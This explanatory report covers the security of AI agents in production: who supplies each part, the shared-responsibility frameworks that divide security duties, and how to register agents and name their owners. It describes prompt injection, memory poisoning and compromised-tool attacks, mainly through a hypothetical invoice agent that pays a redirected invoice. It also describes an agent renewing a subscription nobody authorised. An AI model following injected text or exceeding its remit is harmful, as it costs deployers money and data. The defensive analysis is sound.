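# Securing AI agents in production: who is responsible, what is sold, and what can be checked

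## What an AI agent in production is, and who supplies its parts

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, on behalf of a person or organisation. A language model is the kind of program behind a chatbot, which takes in text and produces text. In an agent, some of the text it produces goes to other software as commands, which can send an email, change a record or make a payment. An agent is "in production" when it does this on live business systems rather than in a trial. The organisation that puts it into production is its deployer.

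The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The brief's working definition, which is close to the one above, is a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. This covers assistants that run code, agents that browse the web, agents that edit software, and large systems in which one agent assigns sub-tasks to others.

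Estimates of how many businesses run agents depend a lot on who is asked. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions against reading it as a count of firms.

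Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI of some kind. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found a much lower share in June 2026, when about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff used any AI technology, and only 10% of those said they used it extensively. The two surveys cover different countries and ask different questions, but a gap that large probably means McKinsey reached unusually keen adopters. The ONS does not count agents separately, so its figures imply that at most 35% of these businesses use them, and the true share is likely well below that. Agents are now common in big companies, but only a minority of other businesses use them.

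### One invoice, handled three ways

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, explains what is new about agents by comparing how three different workers would process an invoice.

An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order (the buyer's record of what it agreed to buy) and with the supplier's record, notices anything odd, and either goes ahead or asks someone. Conventional software applies rules that its developers wrote in advance. It pays if the amounts match and stops if they don't, and it does this the same way every time. A cleverly worded email can't persuade it to act differently, because it doesn't interpret emails.

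An AI agent can interpret an invoice in a layout nobody planned for, look through the related correspondence, choose among its tools, and carry on when some of the information is missing. People want agents for this flexibility, but it also creates a problem. An agent has something like an employee's latitude and works at the speed of software, with no guarantee that it will stop where an employee or conventional software would have.

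OpenAI's example of this going wrong involves no attacker. An invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would leave invoices stuck. An employee would recognise that renewing it is a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would halt because none of its rules covers renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription is part of getting invoices processed, and attempt the payment. The supplier may be approved and the price within the limit, but a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody had asked the agent to enter into contracts.

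A credential is the password, key or token by which a system recognises who is calling it. A valid one shows that the agent may enter the payment system, but not whether the organisation wanted this particular payment. This gap has always existed, but it used to be small because conventional software can do only what its developers wrote, so giving it access came close to approving what it would do with that access. An employee with too much access usually knows roughly what the job is. Neither safeguard applies to an agent, which works out its own route to the goal and may find one that its deployer never considered.

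### The parts, and who supplies them

A hypothetical invoice agent, with illustrative figures, reads the invoices that suppliers email to the deployer, checks each against the purchase orders, and pays up to $5,000 without approval. A person must approve anything larger. One company supplies the model, a second supplies the agent platform (the product on which agents are built and run), and a third supplies the connector that links the platform to the deployer's mailbox and accounting system. The accounting system is the deployer's own.

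Suppose an invoice for $1,200 arrives by email. It goes first to the harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions, tools, memory and execution environment. Here the harness is part of the second company's platform. It assembles one long block of text and sends it to the model. The text contains the deployer's standing instructions, any relevant notes from earlier jobs, a list of available tools and the contents of the email.

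The model returns more text, in this case a request to use a tool. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "look up a purchase order" or "make a payment", and a connector is the software that links such functions to a particular business system. The third company's connector presents a credential to the accounting system and fetches the order. The harness adds the order to the block of text and sends everything to the model again. This time the model outputs a request to pay $1,200 against that order into a stated bank account. The connector passes the request to the accounting system, which makes the payment. The harness may then save a note to memory for use next month, perhaps that this supplier quotes prices before tax.

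So the model only produces requests, and other companies' software carries them out in the accounting system. Someone could add a security check at each hand-over, but everyone involved could also assume that someone else already has.

All of this runs in an execution environment, which can be a laptop, a server, or a container (a walled-off compartment on a server). OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. What the agent can reach depends on the environment's own controls, the credentials and tools available to the agent, and the permissions enforced by the systems it connects to.

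| Part | Who usually supplies it | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A model provider, as an online service | First company |
| Harness | The agent platform's operator, or a deployer that runs its own | Second company |
| Tools and connectors | The platform, outside software companies, or the deployer's developers | Third company |
| Credentials | The deployer grants them; the platform may store them | Granted by the deployer, stored on the second company's platform |
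| Execution environment | Whoever runs the agent: platform or deployer | Second company's servers |
| Memory | Usually whoever runs the harness | Second company's servers |
| Systems the agent acts on | The deployer, or its existing software suppliers | The deployer |

The entries in the table's middle column vary in practice. OpenAI describes set-ups in which the deployer runs everything except the model, which it reaches over the internet. In others, a provider operates both the platform and the harness, and the deployer decides who may start the agent, what data it may see and which actions need approval. In a hybrid set-up, the harness may run on a provider's servers while the connector sits inside the deployer's own network, so a single payment crosses from one company's machines to the other's and back. The deployer remains responsible for a connector it manages, even when a remote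 agent triggers it, which is easy to miss when the whole service comes under one brand name.

Connectors also change, and an update may let one that could only read records alter them. OpenAI therefore treats tools and connectors as a supply chain, in which each item needs a known origin, an owner and a new review when its abilities change. In the invoice agent, the third company could ship such an update without the deployer changing anything.

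The Frontier Model Forum lists even more parties with a role, including the users who grant an agent its permissions and the merchants and websites it deals with, which have no agreement with the deployer. Suppliers publish their views of who secures what in documents called shared responsibility models. OpenAI's view is that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI has an interest in this position because it sells models, but a deployer would be unwise to plan on someone else being responsible.

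### Attacks, and plain mistakes

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text where the agent will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. This is possible in the $1,200 invoice example because the deployer's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model in the same block of text, and the model has to distinguish instructions from material to work on using only that text. The Frontier Model Forum attributes the weakness to this lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Developers train models to give the deployer's instructions priority, which makes the attack less likely to work but not impossible.

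Prompt injection can be direct, when the person using the system types the malicious text, or indirect, when the text is in a web page, a document or a tool's output. The indirect kind is the main concern for an invoice agent, because its job is to open mail from outside the company and anyone who knows the address can write to it. The Forum's example is an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Prompt injection is older than agents, but it mostly made plain chatbots give bad answers, whereas an agent can act on the injected instructions.

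In memory poisoning, an attacker gets something false or harmful into the notes an agent keeps between jobs, and the agent goes on acting on it after the original message is gone. For example, an attacker's email in March might lead the invoice agent to record that a supplier has changed banks. The agent might then send a payment to the wrong account in June, when a genuine invoice arrives, and an investigator who looked only at June's mail would find nothing wrong. If several users or agents share one memory, the damage can spread to work the attacker never touched.

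A compromised tool is worse than ordinary compromised software because its output goes straight into the text that the model works from. The Forum therefore counts a bad tool as a way to deliver prompt injection, in addition to the usual danger that malicious code runs with whatever access the tool has. An attacker who controlled the invoice agent's connector could tamper with payments directly, or could return a doctored purchase order and let the agent make the payment itself.

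The Forum separates out failures that involve no attacker, in which the user makes a harmless request and the agent tries to fulfil it in a way the user did not intend. The subscription renewal was one example. Another might occur if a supplier re-sends an unpaid invoice under a new number and the agent pays both.

An attack and a mistake can look identical in the accounts, since in both cases money has gone where it shouldn't, but the difference affects which remedy works. A filter that spots malicious text in emails won't stop the renewal or the double payment, because neither email contained any. A cap on amounts or a list of approved payees won't stop them either if the sum is small and the supplier is genuine. A limit tied to the task and enforced outside the agent would help, though a deployer who thinks only about hackers will tend to buy the filter and neglect the limit. Under such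 a limit, the agent may pay only against an open purchase order, once for each order, and anything else goes to a person. That would stop the double payment, and the renewal too unless someone had already ordered it. An attacker would also have to find a real order to quote, which reduces what security people call the blast radius, the harm an agent could still do after all enforced limits have worked.

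(Criminals also use agents of their own to attack other people's systems. That is a different subject, and the Forum too keeps it apart from the security of agents that a business has put to honest work.)

### Why checking each part misses the harm

Businesses already use access control software, which checks whether a particular user may perform a particular action on a particular resource. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that checking each action separately is the wrong approach for agents, because the risk lies in sequences of individually permitted steps that add up to something no one authorised.

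One of Tallam's cases is an agent that reads a confidential record and later, in the same session, sends a message outside the company. Either step may be fine alone, but together they may leak the record. An access-control system that decides each request independently cannot use the earlier read as a reason to block the message.

Access control systems are also designed for a single caller. Agents often work in a chain, in which a manager instructs one agent, which passes part of the job to another, which calls a tool. Access control typically identifies only the agent that made the call, leaving out the information needed to judge whether the manager's instruction covered it.

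Computer scientists have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program with more authority than they have to use that authority on their behalf. For example, a fraudster with no login to the deployer's accounting system could try to use the invoice agent's access by sending the agent an email.

Tallam proposes a particular design and supports most of it with argument rather than tests on live agents. One can doubt the design and still accept the diagnosis that an agent's security depends on the whole deployed system and cannot be judged from the model, the harness or the connector alone.

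Another illustrative invoice, for $4,800, quotes a real, open purchase order whose details the sender has stolen. The sender has also hidden a line of text stating that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to the new account. The model outputs a payment request naming that account, and the harness relays it. The connector delivers a correctly formed request to the accounting system, which finds a valid credential and an amount under $5,000, and pays.

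Afterwards, all three suppliers and whoever runs the accounting system can truthfully show from their logs that their part worked as designed. Yet any of them might have stopped the payment. The model provider could have trained its model to resist such text better, the platform could have flagged a changed bank account, the connector's supplier could have made it reject account numbers, and the deployer could have set its accounting system to pay only into accounts already on file. Each also had some reason to think that one of the others would stop the payment.

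## Dividing security duties between suppliers and the deployer

The nearest precedent for dividing these duties is cloud computing. A company that rents servers or software over the internet has to agree with the provider on who secures what. Usually, the provider secures the service and the customer secures what it puts there, a division known as the shared responsibility model. The provider is at fault for a break-in at the data centre, for example, and the customer for leaving a folder of payroll records open to the public. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Shared Responsibility Model Explained* (2020), by the security vendor CloudPassage, lists applications and data among the things that remain partly the customer's job after a move to the cloud.

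How security duties are divided depends on how much the customer rents. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents bare computing power and secures nearly everything it runs there. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the layer on which customers build their applications. Under software as a service (SaaS), the provider runs the finished application, and the customer mainly decides who may use it and what data goes in.

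According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an essay by technology analysts, early cloud adopters often mistakenly believed that Amazon or their software supplier was safeguarding their data just because it was in the cloud.

### How agents strain the cloud model

The cloud model works because the supplier and customer both know where the boundary between their duties is, and a fault usually lies on one side of it. An agent, however, constantly passes text across that boundary. A weakness in the invoice agent's model can drain money from the deployer's bank account. A broad permission in the accounting system, harmless for years, can turn a small model error into a large loss.

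AI systems also involve more parties than the two in the cloud model. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, has its own proposal for AI systems. Its announcement (CoSAI, 2026) describes what usually happens after an incident. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to the customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model, and all of them may be right.

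SiliconANGLE's analysts think a model for agents should map the steps of a decision rather than the layers of technology in the cloud model. Those steps are what the business wanted, the authority it gave the agent, the action the agent took, the consequences and the recovery. In the subscription renewal, every layer of technology worked, and the fault was in the authority step.

The analysts also distinguish three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Responsibility means performing a task, accountability means answering for the result, and liability means bearing the cost, which is a matter for contracts and law. A supplier can be responsible for running a control while its customer is accountable for the result.

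### One accountable party for each component

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved in May, keeps the idea of a stack but expands it to five layers. The invoice agent has parts in each layer.

| Layer | What it covers | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | What the AI is for, and which laws and policies apply | The decision to let an agent pay invoices |
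| Information | The data the system uses, and who may see it | Emails, purchase orders, supplier records |
| Application | The software around the model, including agents and their tools | Standing instructions, connector, payment checks |
| Platform | The services that run models and agents | The second company's servers |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The first company's model |

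CoSAI then defines eight roles. Four are on the technical side: the model provider, the operator that serves the model to others, the AI platform provider (which supplies computing infrastructure) and the agentic platform provider (which supplies the harness and the means to build agents). The other four are the data provider, the application developer, the people who govern AI systems and the people who use them.

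The central rule is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per component", though others may do the work or support it. In CoSAI's tables, for example, the organisation using the AI is accountable for identity and access management, but the platform provider is responsible for carrying it out. The application developer is accountable for plug-ins and data connections, and the model provider for the model's own safety systems.

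One company can hold several roles, though. The deployer of the invoice agent wrote its instructions and chose its tools on the second company's platform, which makes the deployer the application developer as well as the governing organisation. A duty that moves from "organisation" to "application developer" in CoSAI's tables may therefore stay with the same company.

CoSAI divides responsibility according to an agent's autonomy, which it grades from L0 (the software only provides information) to L5 (it makes decisions across several domains that people review afterwards). At the bottom of the scale, the organisation deploying the agent is accountable for everything it does. In the middle, where a person approves the agent's plans or actively supervises it, accountability for its behaviour shifts to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer shares that accountability with the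 agentic platform provider, while the organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries.

The invoice agent operates at two levels. Above $5,000, a person approves each payment, which is L2. Below $5,000, the agent pays by itself and people handle only the exceptions, which is L4. On a literal reading, the second company would share accountability for the agent's conduct on a $4,800 invoice but not on a $5,200 one. CoSAI asks organisations to give each agent a single level, so it probably makes sense to class this one by what it can do unsupervised.

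### The chatbot that leaked personal data

CoSAI works through the example of a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past its safeguards, and the chatbot discloses other people's personal data.

The model followed text it should have ignored. The model provider is accountable for that weakness, and for describing known weaknesses in the model card, the document that accompanies a model. The platform provider is accountable for keeping its customers' processes apart, so that a break-in at one doesn't spread to others. The application developer is accountable for the safeguards around the model, for checking inputs, and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could read, and planning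 for incidents.

This division of duties is better than the parties blaming each other, because each has something specific to examine and repair and can start before anyone decides who was at fault for the leak.

But some of these duties would have done much more than others to prevent the leak. If the database had returned only the logged-in customer's record, the model would still have followed the injected instructions, but the attacker would have obtained only his own address. Better training of the model would have made the leak less likely, and isolating the platform's customers from one another would have made no difference. CoSAI assigns the duties without ranking them, but a deployer with a limited budget needs to know which matter most.

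### One owner for the whole agent

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists 247 control objectives in its AI Controls Matrix and divides them among five roles in the supply chain. Each objective states what security measures should achieve. The five roles are the cloud service provider, the model provider, the orchestrated service provider (roughly, a company that ties models and other services together), the application provider and the AI customer.

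The Alliance designed that matrix for AI services in general, and it doesn't fully settle who is responsible when agents act on their own, keep memories, use other organisations' tools or hand work to sub-agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released in June, therefore maps the existing assignments onto a ten-layer design for agents and identifies the gaps. The design comes from a companion paper, the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026).

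The bigger addition is the agent owner, who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. The Alliance also defines chains of accountability for sub-agents. If the invoice agent asked another company's agent to look up a supplier's details and got the wrong ones, the invoice agent's owner would still be accountable for the payment. The chain would show how the lookup was passed to the other company's agent.

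At first sight this contradicts CoSAI, which spreads accountability over many components, while the Alliance puts all of it in one place. I think the two fit together once the question is clear. CoSAI's answer is useful to someone who needs a component repaired, and the Alliance's to someone who wants to know why $4,800 went to a stranger. A supplier can neglect its component and the owner can still be accountable for the payment. (Who inside the deployer should be the owner is a separate problem.)

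### Who runs the agent, and who controls each layer

OpenAI divides security duties first by who operates the agent. If the deployer runs everything except the model, the agent is enterprise-managed, and the deployer manages its credentials and access controls. If the agent is platform-managed, its operator secures the service and infrastructure and keeps customers separated from one another. In both cases, the deployer decides on access and approvals.

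The operator and the deployer share responsibility for credentials. An operator that stores them is responsible for protecting them and enforcing the access they give. The deployer is responsible for keeping that access narrow, setting it up correctly and checking that it works as intended. If a thief steals the invoice agent's credential from the operator's servers, the operator has failed to protect it. If that credential also opened the payroll system, the deployer has also failed to keep the agent's access narrow.

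OpenAI warns that parts of a managed platform's infrastructure may be opaque to the customer, and advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply about the controls it runs.

The Frontier Model Forum divides duties by what each party can control. Model developers should anticipate how people will deploy their models and work on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers should isolate the agent, restrict its access, monitor it and, where appropriate, keep logs. Users decide what to use an agent for, and merchants and websites that deal with it may be able to detect how much authority it has.

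The Forum defines companies that supply tools and harnesses but assigns them no specific duties. In the invoice agent, these are the second and third companies, whose software handles every step between the model and the accounting system. CoSAI is more useful here because it makes agentic platform providers responsible for isolating agents and securely storing the state of long jobs, and gives them primary responsibility for safety controls on tool use.

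The Forum also distinguishes models and harnesses, which fail in ways that are hard to predict, from the execution environment and access to tools, which suit fixed rules that either permit an action or don't. A deployer can therefore fully carry out a duty such as preventing the agent from paying into a new bank account, but no model provider can yet fully ensure that a model never follows instructions in a stranger's email.

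### The invoice agent's duties in two set-ups

The table below shows an example of how security duties could be divided for the invoice agent. In the self-hosted version, the deployer runs its own harness and the third company's connector on its own servers, so the second company has no role. In the platform-managed version, the second company runs the harness and the connector.

| Duty | Self-hosted | Platform-managed |
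|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist injected instructions, and publish its known weaknesses | First company | First company |
| Secure the model service and the data it receives | First company | First company |
| Patch the harness and isolate its environment | Deployer | Second company |
| Keep the platform's other customers away from the agent's data and memory | Does not arise | Second company |
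| Protect the stored credential for the accounting system | Deployer | Second company |
| Decide what that credential allows | Deployer | Deployer |
| Write the agent's standing instructions | Deployer | Deployer |
| Fix flaws in the connector's code | Third company | Third company |
| Review connector updates that add new actions | Deployer | Deployer, if the platform lets it hold updates back |
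| Decide what the agent may save to memory | Deployer | Deployer |
| Log each step the agent takes | Deployer | Second company |
| Enforce the $5,000 limit, and pay only into bank accounts on file | Deployer | Deployer |
| Provide a way to stop the agent | Deployer | Second company |
| Decide when to stop it | Deployer | Deployer |
| Answer for the payment | Deployer | Deployer |

Moving to a managed platform cuts the deployer's duties from eleven to seven. The four it removes are upkeep tasks: patching, storing the credential, logging and supplying the off switch. The deployer keeps almost all the duties concerning what the agent may do.

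The $4,800 invoice with the changed bank details would therefore have been paid in either set-up. Paying only into accounts on file would certainly have stopped it, and that control is the deployer's responsibility in both columns. CoSAI's "safety controls around tool execution" could include requiring the second company to flag a changed bank account, but the phrase could also mean something much narrower. A deployer that relies on such a check should get the second company to confirm it in writing.

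### Prompt injection and the one-party rule

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party is hard to apply to prompt injection. In the chatbot example, four parties are accountable for different parts of a single leak. Applying the rule to components partly resolves this, since each party has its own, but CoSAI's own tables don't always keep the components separate.

One of those tables assigns accountability for each kind of text that reaches a model. The customer is accountable for what users type, however it rents the system. For documents the system retrieves, the table lists the customer under IaaS, the application developer under SaaS, and "Shared" under PaaS. The invoice agent runs on PaaS, and its most dangerous input is an email from a stranger. The deployer is accountable for that email if it counts as user input. If it counts as a retrieved document, accountability is shared, and the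 table doesn't specify how to divide it.

The rule has other exceptions. Two parties share accountability for the behaviour of the most autonomous agents, as described above. CoSAI also names two accountable parties for each of three of its five layers, namely information, application and platform. The rule works best as an instruction to keep dividing a duty until one party is accountable for each part, which CoSAI has not finished doing.

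It is harder to say what being accountable for a model's "susceptibility" requires, because every current model has some and CoSAI sets no level that counts as too much. Anthropic acknowledged in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that there was no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agent systems resist prompt injection. Companies test their own systems by their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. A model provider could therefore publish a frank account of its model's weaknesses and reasonably claim to have done its duty, and the deployer would have no agreed measure for disputing that claim.

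CoSAI also attaches no consequences to failure, leaving penalties and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. This is reasonable for a voluntary body that cannot impose them, but it means a model provider risks very little by accepting accountability under the framework.

### Who can fix a weakness, and who pays for it

Suppliers were involved in at least three of the four proposals. OpenAI sells models, and the Frontier Model Forum represents companies that develop them. CoSAI credits Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others, with contributing to its framework. This involvement is a reason to check whom the proposals burden, but it doesn't make them wrong. A purely self-serving committee would have been unlikely to make model providers accountable for prompt injection at all.

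In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. His opening example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

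Anderson argued that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails. Prompt injection fits this pattern well. Only the model provider can retrain the model, unless it lets customers do so. But if the invoice agent follows a hidden instruction, the deployer loses $4,800, while the model provider risks losing a customer at most.

The risk of losing customers would give providers a strong incentive to make their models safer if buyers could tell which models were safer. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when they can't. A used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so buyers lower their offers to $1,000 and only bad cars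 are sold. The analogy is imperfect, and providers do compete on reputation, but without an independent measure of resistance to prompt injection, a provider that spends heavily on it will struggle to charge more.

Suppliers reply that only the deployer decides what an agent can access. The same model may write poems for one customer and pay invoices for another, and the provider chose neither job. Anthropic says it trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic for attacks and hires outsiders to test its defences, but that even together these measures are "not a guarantee". It asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that an injection that does little in a tightly confined agent could cause a serious leak in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

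This is a good argument, and it exposes a weakness in the comparison with cash machines. Unlike a Dutch bank customer, who could do nothing about the bank's security, the invoice agent's deployer can do a great deal to secure the agent. If model providers covered every loss, deployers would have less reason to secure their agents. Anderson's logic therefore supports leaving the deployer to bear losses caused by loose permissions.

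This doesn't support leaving the deployer with all the costs, because the deployer can't retrain the model and may not know about settings that a platform chose on its behalf. Anderson explained such settings by the platform seller's incentives. Sellers want outside developers to build on their platforms, and compulsory security makes developers' work harder, so platforms tend to ship with weak protection and leave users to manage the consequences. He was writing about Windows, but agent platforms have much the same reason to make connecting things easy.

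### Two weaknesses that suppliers left to their customers

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal work, and its Now Assist product includes AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security firm AppOmni had found a way to make a harmless agent recruit more powerful ones, which could then read or change records. This was possible partly because Now Assist, by default, put agents into the same team and made each new agent discoverable by the others.

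ServiceNow said the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. AppOmni agreed that the behaviour depended entirely on settings customers could control. Customers could, for instance, require supervision for powerful agents or put agents with different duties into separate teams.

ServiceNow had chosen the settings, although the cloud model makes settings the customer's job and so seems to make this the customer's problem. CoSAI's framework, published six months later with ServiceNow among the contributors, doesn't settle who is responsible. It lists ServiceNow's agents as an example of SaaS, where the provider handles safety systems and orchestration (the coordination of agents and tools) and the customer handles configuration. Each side could cite this table against the other, because one agent recruiting another is orchestration and the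 switch that allows it is configuration.

Customers also had little published evidence for judging the defaults. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, found a programme for reporting vulnerabilities in ServiceNow's agents, but no published safety evaluations, outside testing or details of how the agents were contained. SiliconANGLE's analysts say vendors should be responsible for safe, fully tested defaults. That seems right, because a vendor can change a default once, and otherwise each customer would have to discover the problem.

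The other case concerns Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude to software on a user's computer. In February 2026, the security firm LayerX reported a weakness affecting 50 extensions and potentially more than 10,000 users, and gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

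Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", the attacks that the product's designers set out to defend against. It reasoned that users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to grant, and should be as careful with them as with any other third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX objected that these tools are useful only if people give them deep access to sensitive data, and that AI companies then don't consider themselves responsible for the users' security. He called for a shared responsibility model that makes clear who secures each layer.

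Anthropic's position is easier to defend than ServiceNow's in one respect, because users choose to install an extension, whereas a default applies unless someone changes it. But Anthropic distributes the extensions through its own marketplace, and according to LayerX they run with full privileges on the user's computer, without a sandbox. Users who install one have no say in how Anthropic designed the system that runs it.

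In both cases the supplier's response left customers with work to do, and they learned of it only after an outsider investigated. A deployer can find some of these gaps earlier. In the first 30 days of CoSAI's implementation plan, organisations list their AI systems and suppliers, look for unclear boundaries and review contracts. They then write the division of duties into those contracts. The entries marked "shared" deserve the most attention. For the invoice agent, shared accountability for a stranger's email could be split into two duties. The second company would label all text from outside the deployer as untrusted before the model receives it, and the deployer would decide which mailboxes the agent may read.

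## Listing the agents and naming an owner for each

A contract can give the deployer a duty, but someone there still has to carry it out, and nobody can do that for an agent they don't know exists. Unknown agents are common. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of enterprises had some, and in another, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unapproved agents.

Many of these probably come from staff trying to save time. An accounts assistant tired of chasing late invoices can connect an agent to her mailbox in minutes, while getting permission might take a month. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) describes a survey of American and British employees that the security vendor BlackFog commissioned. It found that 49% used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, and 71% thought the gains from such tools outweighed the risk to data. Those figures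 cover AI tools of every kind, so the share running agents is presumably smaller.

### Where to look for agents

Suppose the deployer has two agents. One is the approved invoice agent. The other belongs to the assistant, who runs it on her work laptop under her own login, and nobody else knows about it.

The easiest place to start is the agent platform's list, which usually gives each agent's creator and connected tools. It will include the invoice agent but not the assistant's agent, which she built elsewhere, or agents that come as features of other software.

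Login and token records have wider coverage because they can reveal agents on any platform, along with what those agents can reach. When someone lets an agent into a company mailbox, the login system often issues a token, a key that works without a password, and records who granted it and what it permits. But if an agent uses a shared account or a person's own account, the records don't distinguish its activity from that of the account's other users. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 43% of organisations ran agents on shared or generic accounts and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity.

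Network traffic might expose her, because an agent on a company laptop has to contact a model unless the model runs there too. But an ordinary chatbot may use the same address, and the traffic is normally encrypted, so the deployer learns only that the laptop often contacts an AI company. The approved agent is harder to detect this way because it runs on the second company's servers and calls the first company's model from there. The deployer's network carries, at most, the connector's calls to the mailbox and the accounting system.

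Expense claims and card statements show subscriptions and usually who paid for them, which is a good starting point for finding an owner. They miss free accounts and anything bundled with software the company already buys, and they arrive weeks late.

These records are worth comparing. If a monthly payment to an agent platform has no matching entry on any list, it's worth asking about. Security companies sell products that do the comparison automatically, but they can't find an agent that left no trace in the records they read. For the assistant's agent, the best method may be to ask staff what they're running and promise not to punish anyone who answers.

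Jai Dargan, whose company Hydden sells identity software, pointed out to Stojan that a quarterly review will miss an agent that exists for only a minute. The practical solution is to list whatever creates these short-lived agents and make its owner responsible for all of them.

### What to record about each one

In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv says that many organisations have no reliable inventory of where their agents operate, what identities they use, what data they can reach and what actions they can take. Pez Nikpour of the consultancy Slalom adds ownership and intended purpose to that list. Both firms sell help with this, but all six are sensible fields for a register. The example entry below also includes what someone would need to stop the agent at short notice.

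| Field | Entry for the invoice agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that match an open purchase order |
| Owner | Ana Ruiz, head of accounts payable |
| Deputy | The financial controller |
| Operators of its controls | Platform team (credential, connector); finance systems team (payment limits) |
| Suppliers | First company (model), second (platform), third (connector) |
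| Identity | Its own account, which no person or other agent uses |
| Can read | Invoice mailbox, purchase orders, supplier records |
| Can do | Pay up to $5,000 without approval, only into bank accounts on file |
| Who may instruct it | Accounts payable staff; nobody by email |
| Other agents it uses | None |
| Alerts go to | Accounts payable queue and the platform team's duty engineer |
| Who may stop it | Owner, deputy, duty engineer, security team |
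| Logs | Second company's servers, with a daily copy to the deployer |
| Next review | 1 March, or sooner if the connector, the model or the owner changes |

The purpose has to be narrow enough to exclude some actions. "Process invoices" would arguably cover the subscription renewal that OpenAI warned about, but "pay supplier invoices that match an open purchase order" wouldn't, unless the renewal already had a purchase order.

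A register goes out of date quickly if nothing depends on it. One fix is a rule that the platform team issues no credential to an agent without an entry, and withdraws the credential when a review date passes. Deloitte, the consultancy, suggests measuring the percentage of agents that an organisation has inventoried and assigned to an owner. This measure is useful, but a company can't count agents it hasn't found, so one that never looks for unapproved agents can easily score 100%.

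### Who should own an agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's Agent 3SRM calls for an owner who answers for everything the agent does, but the deployer has to choose that person. The invoice agent has four plausible owners, and each would catch different problems.

Accounts payable is the business unit that benefits. Its head can change the agent's job, lower its limit or go back to paying invoices by hand. Her staff know the suppliers, so they are the most likely to notice a double payment. They won't see hidden text in an email or a connector update that adds new powers without notice. The unit also saves work on every payment that needs no approval, so it will be tempted to raise the $5,000 limit. If losses come out of its own budget, it has a reason not to, which is Anderson's argument about incentives applied inside one company.

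The platform team can disable the agent's credential within minutes and can see which version of each component is running. But when the agent pays a supplier $4,800, the team can't tell whether the company owed that money.

A chief information security officer (CISO) can cut off access across the whole company and may recognise an attack that has already hit another department. But security teams find it harder to spot mistakes that involve no attacker. A double payment, for example, sets off no security alarm. A CISO also gets the blame when an agent fails but little of the credit for what it saves, and so has a reason to refuse agents that would benefit the company. Deloitte argues that the CISO should help define controls and escalation without becoming the default owner of the business outcome.

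A risk committee can refuse to approve an agent or settle a dispute between finance and security. It sees the whole company, but only through what people report to it, and it can't stop a payment at two in the morning. Each member may also assume that another is paying attention.

The head of accounts payable is the best owner for the invoice agent, because the most important decision is whether the company wants a payment made. She will still need the others. Deloitte recommends a business owner, a technical owner and a risk-oversight owner for each significant use of AI, plus a map of who can approve the agent and who can pause it. Calling all three "owner" can cause confusion, and Deloitte itself says that having one accountable owner makes it clear who is ultimately responsible.

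### Answering for an agent without running its controls

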